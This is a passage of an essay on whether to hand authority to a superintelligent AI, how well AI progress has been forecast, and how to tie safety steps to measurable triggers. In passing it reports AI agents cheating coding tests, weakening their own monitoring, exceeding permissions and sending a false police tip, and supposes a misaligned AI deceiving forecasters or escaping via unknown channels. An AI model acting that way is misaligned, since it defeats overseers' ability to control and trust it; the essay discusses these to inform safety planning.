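A commenter quoted in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* imagines a milder possibility, in which a single superintelligence enforces a few hard limits, especially on building other superintelligences, and leaves people plenty of freedom within them. This resembles the night-watchman state in political theory, which protects people from force and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Under this arrangement, people would keep most everyday choices but could no longer change the limits.

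Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects that even under a kind AI ruler, people would be well looked after but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to living in it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

Alexander and Teslo therefore disagree about whether self-government matters only for its results. If it does, a competent AI ruler is an improvement. If people also have a claim to run their own affairs, even badly, good results can't fully make up for losing self-government. But the comparison with a service is a problem for Alexander even if only results matter. People trust a service partly because they can dismiss a provider whose work gets worse, so the comparison supports giving AI a large role in government that people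 can take back more than it supports a permanent handover.

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of AI safety researchers outside the AI companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of handoverism. She had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay, so the estimate is a rough impression. Some of those she describes don't want a handover but see no alternative. One employee of a large AI company told her that a handover was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Ball, who rejects this attitude, calls it "the silent consensus" in an essay of that name (2026).

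Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on 25 November, that it is common inside Anthropic to think people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. People familiar with internal discussions there told her that some employees think people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, since people have good reason to drive less once there is statistical evidence that a machine drives more safely. The comparison is much weaker for government, because cars make millions of similar journeys and their crashes are easy to count, while a country has one energy policy at a time and may argue about the results for decades.

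Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says that efficiency and security never justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he says could save many lives. According to Castro, he compares the question to the old argument about autocracy and says that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-rule. Axios stood by its reporting.

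Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that people could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Mills's first article, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that they should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. These statements fit the distinction he now draws, but they leave open what he would do about life-critical decisions that are also political, such as when to fire a weapon or close a border.

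Amodei's rivals say similar things. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* lists as a principle that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs. Amodei accuses rivals of repeating such slogans without changing their products. He has a point, but it also applies to Anthropic. All these companies are automating more and more work, and a company can oppose handover in principle while selling products that bring it about.

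As Mowshowitz describes it, the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal is for people to stay in control by using AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Barak says that people will quickly lose control on the current path, and that his proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress. He doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

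Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praises Barak's post but thinks it confirms that nobody has a real plan. He doesn't want a handover either, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, involves something worse or would soon fail. This is a strong challenge to company leaders who promise human control, because the competition that favours the less supervised of two companies would also weaken their promises. But his own alternative, a ban on superintelligence, would also have to survive changes of government, cheating and persuasion for decades. A ban might still be easier, because the people enforcing it would not have to supervise something more capable than themselves.

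### Four arrangements compared

Much of this argument mixes up arrangements that carry different risks. Amodei, for example, defends delegating tasks while rejecting permanent handover.

| Arrangement | Errors it removes | Errors it adds | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating tasks | Human slips and delays in those tasks | Unnoticed faults, growing dependence | Yes, while they can still do the work another way |
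| A limited period of human direction | A permanent choice made too early | Operators' mistakes during the period, and a bad ending to it | Yes, until it ends |
| Permanent human authority | Staking everything on one AI's values | Manipulation, capture, bad succession and drift, for ever | Yes, unless a faction captures it |
| Permanent handover | All later mistakes by human rulers | A wrong choice of AI or instructions, which nobody can correct | No |

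Delegation is the easiest to reverse, but many delegations together can be hard to undo. Suppose a government gives AI 100 functions, from issuing passports to balancing the power grid, and has one team that can take back one function a month. Taking back all of them would take more than eight years, and by then its officials will have lost much of the skill to do the work. A government that wants delegation to stay reversible therefore has to limit how many functions it delegates and occasionally practise taking one back.

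A limited period of human direction gives people time to study their systems and argue about what should follow. Its main weakness is that the people in charge may refuse to end it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave the power back. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later took it for life. An obedient superintelligence would make such a refusal much harder to resist. But a deadline could also force people to make a permanent choice before they are ready.

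*What Success Might Look Like* makes the best case for permanent human authority, arguing that it keeps other choices open. People can keep correcting their mistakes, and if they ever find a set of values good enough for an AI to follow for all time, they can adopt it then. But "permanent" here means only that nobody has yet decided to stop, so the argument supports a long but limited period of human authority equally well. To stay in charge forever, people would have to keep reducing the yearly risk of irrecoverable error. Tegmark also objects on moral grounds that a conscious superintelligence might suffer in permanent confinement.

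Permanently handing power to an AI would end human coups, bad successions and mistakes by tired reviewers. It would also make the AI's flaws permanent. The AI might choose to give power back, but people could not force it to.

### One choice that has to be right

The strongest practical advantage of handing over is that people have to get far fewer decisions right. The company that had to make 365,000 decisions needed an error rate of about 3 in 100 million for a 99% chance of success. People who make only one decision need an error rate of 1 in 100, which is roughly what trained people achieve in good conditions.

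But choosing a permanent ruler for humanity would be an unfamiliar task for anyone. HEART's maximum adjustment for an unfamiliar task would raise an error rate of 1 in 100 to about 17 in 100. Multiplying that by its maximum for time pressure would make a mistake practically certain. HEART was designed for industrial jobs, and combining its adjustments probably overstates the risk, so these numbers are only a rough warning.

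The single choice to hand over also involves several other decisions. People have to decide which AI to trust, what to tell it, whether the evidence about its values is good enough, and who may decide on everyone's behalf. If they tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit, the outcome depends almost entirely on its values, and it might become very good at looking trustworthy to the people judging it. They will probably also use AI systems to help them judge, which brings the risk of shared errors. Until they hand over, people have to direct the candidate and every other powerful system without a serious error. Handover therefore shortens the time the direction assumption has to hold, but it adds a decision that people can never correct.

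Waiting to hand over gives people time to learn, but it also exposes them to more years of their own mistakes. Suppose people in charge have a 1% risk of making an irrecoverable error each year, and the chance of choosing the wrong AI is 20% now and halves every ten years as people learn more.

| When people hand over | Chance of getting that far | Chance of then choosing well | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
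| At once | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| After 7 years | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| After 30 years | 74% | 97.5% | 72% |
| Never, over 100 years | 37% | no choice to make | 37% |

With these invented numbers, the best time to hand over is after about seven years, though waiting that long adds only two percentage points to the chance of success. The better people are at directing AI, the longer they can wait. If the yearly risk were 0.1% instead, the best time would be after about 38 years, with a 95% chance of success, and people who never handed over would have a 90% chance of getting through the century.

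The calculation assumes that a well-chosen AI stays good forever, which favours handover. It also assumes that people get better at choosing. But if persuasive systems gradually shape the values and beliefs of the people who will choose, the chance of a wrong choice could rise with time, and waiting would make both risks worse.

It also counts a good handover as a complete success, which Teslo would dispute. If a well-run world without self-government is only half as good as one with it, an immediate handover scores 40% instead of 80%, barely above the 37% for a century of quite dangerous human rule. Someone who held that view would strongly prefer to keep people in charge if the yearly risk were 0.1%.

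## How far ahead the arrival can be foreseen

People will do better at staying in charge of a superintelligence if they have prepared, whether they do it for seven years or thirty-eight. It would help to know when it will arrive, how fast AI will improve before then, which abilities it will have and how it will behave. Forecasters have been more accurate on some of these questions than on others.

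### Dates

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would manage various tasks. The combined answers, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), predicted that machines would write high-school essays in 2026 and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals around 2060. Chatbots were writing passable essays by the end of 2022, and AI systems were proving major theorems by 2026, though mostly ones that people had already conjectured. But the researchers' forecast that robots would fold laundry as well as shop staff do by about 2022 was too early.

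A later survey by the same group, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. But researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

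Forecasting platforms, where people compete to be accurate, have not been much steadier. Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) notes that the average estimate on Metaculus for human-level general AI fell from 50 years away to five within four years. Skilled forecasters have also been far off over short periods. In 2021, forecasters recruited for a contest by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. It scored 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with outstanding forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution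 in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians as shocked.

AI companies can see their own unreleased models, which ought to help them forecast. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. A forecast of what is conceivable can hardly be wrong, even if this one looks prescient. OpenAI was more specific in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), where it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

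The significant ones came within nine months. On 1 August 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, OpenAI published ten results that each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. At OpenAI's prices, the computing for all ten would have cost about $2,000. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992–2025. Extrapolating from 1992–2025 would have suggested less than half a problem in those six months. OpenAI's forecast that AI would "soon" handle tasks that take a person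 days or weeks was more accurate.

The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, overestimated the speed of progress, at least at first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Some individual predictions were close. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a Claude model scored 62% at operating a computer in late September 2025, one month late and three points short of the scenario's August target.

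The group has since changed its dates repeatedly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he still gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole research staff, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Good forecasters revise their dates when evidence arrives, but two of Kokotajlo's moved by about a year or more within a few months, so a plan that needs the right year can't rely on them.

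These cases probably make forecasters look worse than they are, because people write about surprises. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all its own predictions for the following year. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Forecasts of dates have been poor overall, although people who expected rapid progress to continue were right about the direction.

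### Trends in task length

Many recent forecasts extrapolate the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is for people, rather than how long the agent can work.

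If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of a task, a curve of this kind is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. The agent then succeeds at half of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 99% of 5-minute tasks. An impressive horizon can therefore coexist with a level of reliability that no operator would accept. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

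*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using newer models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. Going from 8-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work, takes eight doublings. That would take 56 months if each doubling took seven months, 32 months if each took four, and 28 months if each took 3.5.

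The starting point has also moved. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. A month later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

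Others have estimated later horizons indirectly, from models' scores on many benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives one such estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026. It compares this with records of real research work inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months, if each takes 3.5 | If each takes 4 | If each takes 7 |
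|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.0 | 28 | 32 | 56 |
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6, 50% success) | 7.4 | 26 | 30 | 52 |
| 26.7 hours (benchmark estimate, 80% success) | 6.2 | 22 | 25 | 44 |
| 12 minutes (work at OpenAI, 80% success) | 13.3 | 47 | 53 | 93 |

Counting from September 2026, the third row gives dates between July 2028 and spring 2030, and the last row gives dates between late summer 2030 and mid-2034. Naam thinks even those dates are too early, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

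Naam is right that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear tests of success. But an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of the requests at OpenAI are impossible or too vague for anybody, even a perfect agent can't succeed at more than 85% of them, and a slight weakness on longer tasks is enough to make an agent's 80% horizon tiny. Naam discusses this objection, as well as the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied. The 12-minute figure therefore can't simply replace the benchmark figure, but it is a good reason not to treat a 2,000-hour benchmark horizon as the ability to do a person's job for a year.

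Measurement errors matter less than the choice between these rows. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would move the arrival of 2,000-hour tasks by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. For AI, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to regular, so this mostly affects how to interpret the early part of the trend.

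The largest uncertainty may be which horizon matters. Cotra points out that people split a year-long project into pieces, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might together be able to handle a project of any size. At the fast rate, the horizon would grow from 26.7 hours to 80 in less than six months. Cotra doubts that splitting will work completely, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers.

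### The record of pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If the probability is 40%, the word's score is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over a long text it hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better predictions.

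*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's loss figures for models back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

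In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

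The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company has used up its backlog, and loss should soon fall more slowly again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break might be an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI used a small test text, as reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The newsletter's writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks this is possible but unlikely.

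Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. It hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over nearly three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December and stressed that loss leaves this stage out.

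The break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. An earlier acceleration was also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that when developers introduced models that reason at length, progress sped up on several measures, but not on one that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

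Forecasters have therefore been only moderately good at predicting how fast AI will improve. Exponential trends in task length predicted the next year or so much better than intuition did, but they gave little warning of changes in the rate. Even specialists guessed both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought AI might reach 8-hour tasks by August 2025, but acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been slower (Greenblatt, 2025). GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At the time, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which now looks too low.

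### From faster research to warning time

The higher figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as progress about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

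If a dangerous ability is five years away at the old pace, doubling the pace brings it to two and a half years. With METR's range of speedups, it would take between 20 months and nearly four years. These figures assume a constant speedup, so they leave out recursive self-improvement. In models of that process, better AI speeds up research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find, which slows it down.

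Suppose AI can do tasks up to 8 hours long, the next doubling of that length takes four months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If the following doubling needs 1.6 times as much research, it takes 1.6 ÷ 2, or 0.8, times as long. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long.

| Research needed for each new doubling | First two doublings | All eight, to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
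| 1.6 times the last | 7 months | 17 months |
| 2 times the last | 8 months | 32 months |
| 2.4 times the last | 9 months | 66 months |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than two months, far too little to detect with current measurements. By then the planners have about nine months left in the fastest case and nearly five years in the slowest. Taken literally, the fastest case also reaches infinite ability after 20 months, so its assumption must fail at some point. Experiments and chip production take time, which limits how fast ability can grow. METR reported no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

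Warning time can be even shorter than these figures, because it starts only when the evidence is clear to the people who need it. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until late November. A nine-month delay would use up nearly all the time remaining in the fastest case. The public could test the released models in the meantime, but the companies also have stronger models that outsiders can't test. A laboratory may therefore have a year's warning when a government has only a month's.

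### Which abilities come first

Forecasters have predicted the broad order in which AI gains abilities better than the details. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, so AI should improve fastest at coding and mathematics and more slowly at work that needs judgement, and this has largely happened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

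This rule gives planners some idea of which abilities will come first. A reported security hole is easy to check, for example, so they should expect AI to become very good at finding security holes before it becomes a reliable adviser on foreign policy. But they can't use the rule to predict at what level of general progress a particular ability will appear. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness, since "transformative" could describe a new kind of battery or a new kind of weapon.

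Knowing about an ability isn't enough to predict its effects either. METR (2026) found in August that databases of known security flaws were growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers had exploited. Forecasters can also easily be wrong about who will have an ability. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* left the first prediction open and marked the second wrong, because Chinese models with downloadable weights were only three to six months behind.

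### Behaviour

Forecasts of how AI systems will behave are the hardest to grade because few of them are dated, but theorists did predict some general tendencies. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wide range of goals would give AI systems reasons to keep themselves running and acquire resources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that systems might exploit flaws in their rewards instead of doing the intended task. Agents that cheat on coding tests or work around their monitoring fit these warnings well.

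The details were a surprise each time. Nobody could have used Bostrom's argument to predict that Claude would send a false tip to the Philadelphia police, or which of OpenAI's agents would weaken their own monitoring. Behaviour also doesn't follow a smooth trend that forecasters could extend, so nobody could have predicted from older models that GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permissions on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded them. Forecasts have been fair on general tendencies but have failed on what a particular system will do, and operators need to know both.

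### Predicting a smarter mind

Some theorists think this failure is unavoidable. Vinge argued in 1993 that people could foresee very little beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky calls the underlying problem "Vingean uncertainty". Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play those moves and would be at least as good at chess. Yampolskiy generalized this argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

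The argument counts against perfect prediction by an unaided person, but it doesn't show that every decision is unpredictable. A weak chess player can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The argument also has little bearing on the date of arrival while that still depends on human researchers, budgets and factories. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Once AI systems do most of the research, though, the pace depends on ideas that people may not be able to anticipate.

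Yudkowsky accepts that people can predict outcomes without predicting moves. A spectator who couldn't guess Deep Blue's next move could still be confident that it would beat an amateur. People can also predict limits. A superintelligence can't send a signal faster than light, and it can't observe a drug's ten-year effects in a week, although it might find a way to estimate them. People can also predict incentives, because more money or computing power helps with almost any goal.

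However, predicting an outcome requires knowing the goal. Spectators know that Deep Blue is trying to checkmate its opponent, but operators may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do. If they know only that it is capable, they can predict that it will probably get what it wants, which is not reassuring if they have misjudged its aims. Operators can also use a system's incentives to work out what to guard, but not every way it could be attacked. They can foresee that a hostile system would try to keep running and still fail to imagine the method it would use. Physical limits are more dependable for planning, since a machine with no network connection can't send data over a network, whatever it thinks of. But its operators may connect it, or it may find a channel they didn't know about.

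### AI as a forecaster

AI systems may help people see further ahead, since they now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best humans. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson calls a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

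The tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chance limits how well anyone can predict political events. But the bots have been improving quickly, and one summer's tie doesn't show that they have stopped. Even if they never surpass people, they could be very useful. A government could have them forecast thousands of indicators, such as benchmark scores, chip deliveries and the share of research that AI does, and update every forecast daily, which would be too much work for human teams.

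However, matching the best human forecasters may not be enough on questions about AI itself, since people with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal. Bots that learned from the same writing as these forecasters may share their blind spots, and ten bots built on a few similar models may all make the same mistake. Forecasters also improve through feedback, which arrives within months for the questions in these contests, but nobody can score a forecast about how the first superintelligence will behave until it exists.

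A misaligned system would also have a reason to forecast that progress will be slow or that its successors will be harmless. Accurate answers to thousands of short questions would make people trust it, but they would be no evidence that it was honest about the one question where deception would benefit it. Planners can compare its answer with forecasts from people and from other developers' systems. If the answers differ, planners will have to decide which to believe before the outcome is known.

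## How to write a plan that allows for wrong forecasts

Planners who don't know which forecast to believe can tie each step of a plan to something they can observe, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, instead of to a date. They still have to estimate how much time will pass between the observation and the danger, but that is a much smaller forecast than one of the year superintelligence will arrive.

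### Decisions that cannot wait

People can leave most decisions about superintelligence until later, when they will have more evidence and perhaps better AI advice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look for the decisions that can't wait. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce an atomic bomb, so at ten times that speed, governments would have had less than four months to prepare for one. Some opportunities would also pass before good AI advisers existed. For example, people are more willing to sign an agreement to share power while they don't know who will end up with the most.

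Decisions that take a long time to carry out also can't wait. A company can revoke an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but building a data centre that foreign spies would struggle to break into, and training the staff to run it, takes much longer. Planners should therefore start with the decisions that are slow to carry out or impossible to reverse.

### One trigger worked through

Suppose a company wants its strongest models inside an isolated data centre before any of them can do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours. It needs 3 months to measure what a new model can do and 18 months to build the centre, and the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months. In those 21 months, task length will double 5.25 times, which multiplies it by about 38. The company therefore has to start building when its tests show that a model can do 53-hour tasks. If it waited for a result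 of 200 hours, the centre would open almost eight months too late.

If *D* is the dangerous level, *m* the time for measurement, *r* the time for the response and *d* the doubling time, the trigger has to be at

*T* = *D* / 2^((*m* + *r*)/*d*).

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a mistake about it does a lot of damage.

| Doubling time | Growth in 21 months | Trigger needed | Result of using 53 hours anyway |
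|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 times | 250 hours | Ready 16 months early |
| 4 months | 38 times | 53 hours | Ready just in time |
| 3.5 months | 64 times | 31 hours | Nearly 3 months late |
| 2 months | 1,448 times | 1.4 hours | 10.5 months late |

If the doubling time turns out to be two months instead of four, models will be doing tasks 38 times as long as the dangerous level by the time the centre opens. A mistake about the dangerous level matters less. If danger begins at 1,000-hour tasks instead of 2,000-hour ones, the company is four months late.

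The plan also has to specify which measurement to use, because a company that hadn't chosen one in advance would be tempted to choose the most convenient one later. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, so its tests can't reliably show when models reach a 53-hour trigger. The benchmark estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success. If that figure doubles every 3.5 months, models will reach 53 hours around the end of the year. The estimate from real work at OpenAI was 12 minutes, which at the same rate would put the trigger more than two years away.

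The best protection against a wrong estimate of the doubling time is a shorter response. If the company finds a site, gets permits and hires staff now, it might have only six months of work left to do after the trigger. If measurement takes another three months, a 53-hour trigger works as long as the doubling time is at least 1.7 months. But the company may pay for a site years before it needs one. Planners can limit this waste by attaching cheap steps to low triggers and expensive steps to higher ones.

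### Who acts and what would cancel the response

Someone must have the authority to start the response without asking for further permission, and a deputy must be able to start it if that person is away. A few responses are better fully automated. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access and automatically halts training if its monitors detect that a model has got online. It can also stop the output of models used in research within 35 seconds of an instruction.

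A rehearsal should time the whole sequence from alarm to shutdown, including the hours staff spend arguing about whether the alarm is real. Being able to stop a model in 35 seconds helps little if nobody gives the instruction for a week. Rehearsals also show whether people can still do their jobs while the system is off.

The plan should specify what would cancel the response, because managers will hesitate to begin something expensive that they can't end. Suppose construction begins when models reach 53 hours, but a year later they have reached only 105. At that rate, 2,000-hour tasks are more than four years away, and the company could reasonably stop building, though it should probably wait for a second slow measurement, since a developer may fix whatever slowed progress. The decision to cancel shouldn't belong to an executive whose pay depends on the next release.

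### Learning by doing and the first try

Triggers help only if people know what to do after acting on one, and there is a long dispute about whether they can learn this from experience. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they would have no second attempt if the first system able to escape correction killed everyone.

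In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for gradual deployment because releasing a series of increasingly strong systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers correct mistakes while the stakes are low. In 2025, OpenAI described the first human-level general AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

Yudkowsky and OpenAI can agree that people learn from weak systems and that some failures are final. They disagree about whether the faults of the first system able to escape correction will have appeared earlier in weaker systems, where people could repair them. If *t* is the share of dangerous faults that appear early, the earlier formula for the risk left after repairs, *p*(1 − *c*), becomes *p*(1 − *tc*). With a 20% chance of such a fault (*p*) and a 95% chance of repairing one that has appeared (*c*), the risk is still 1% if every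 fault appears early, but it rises to 10.5% if half do and 20% if none do.

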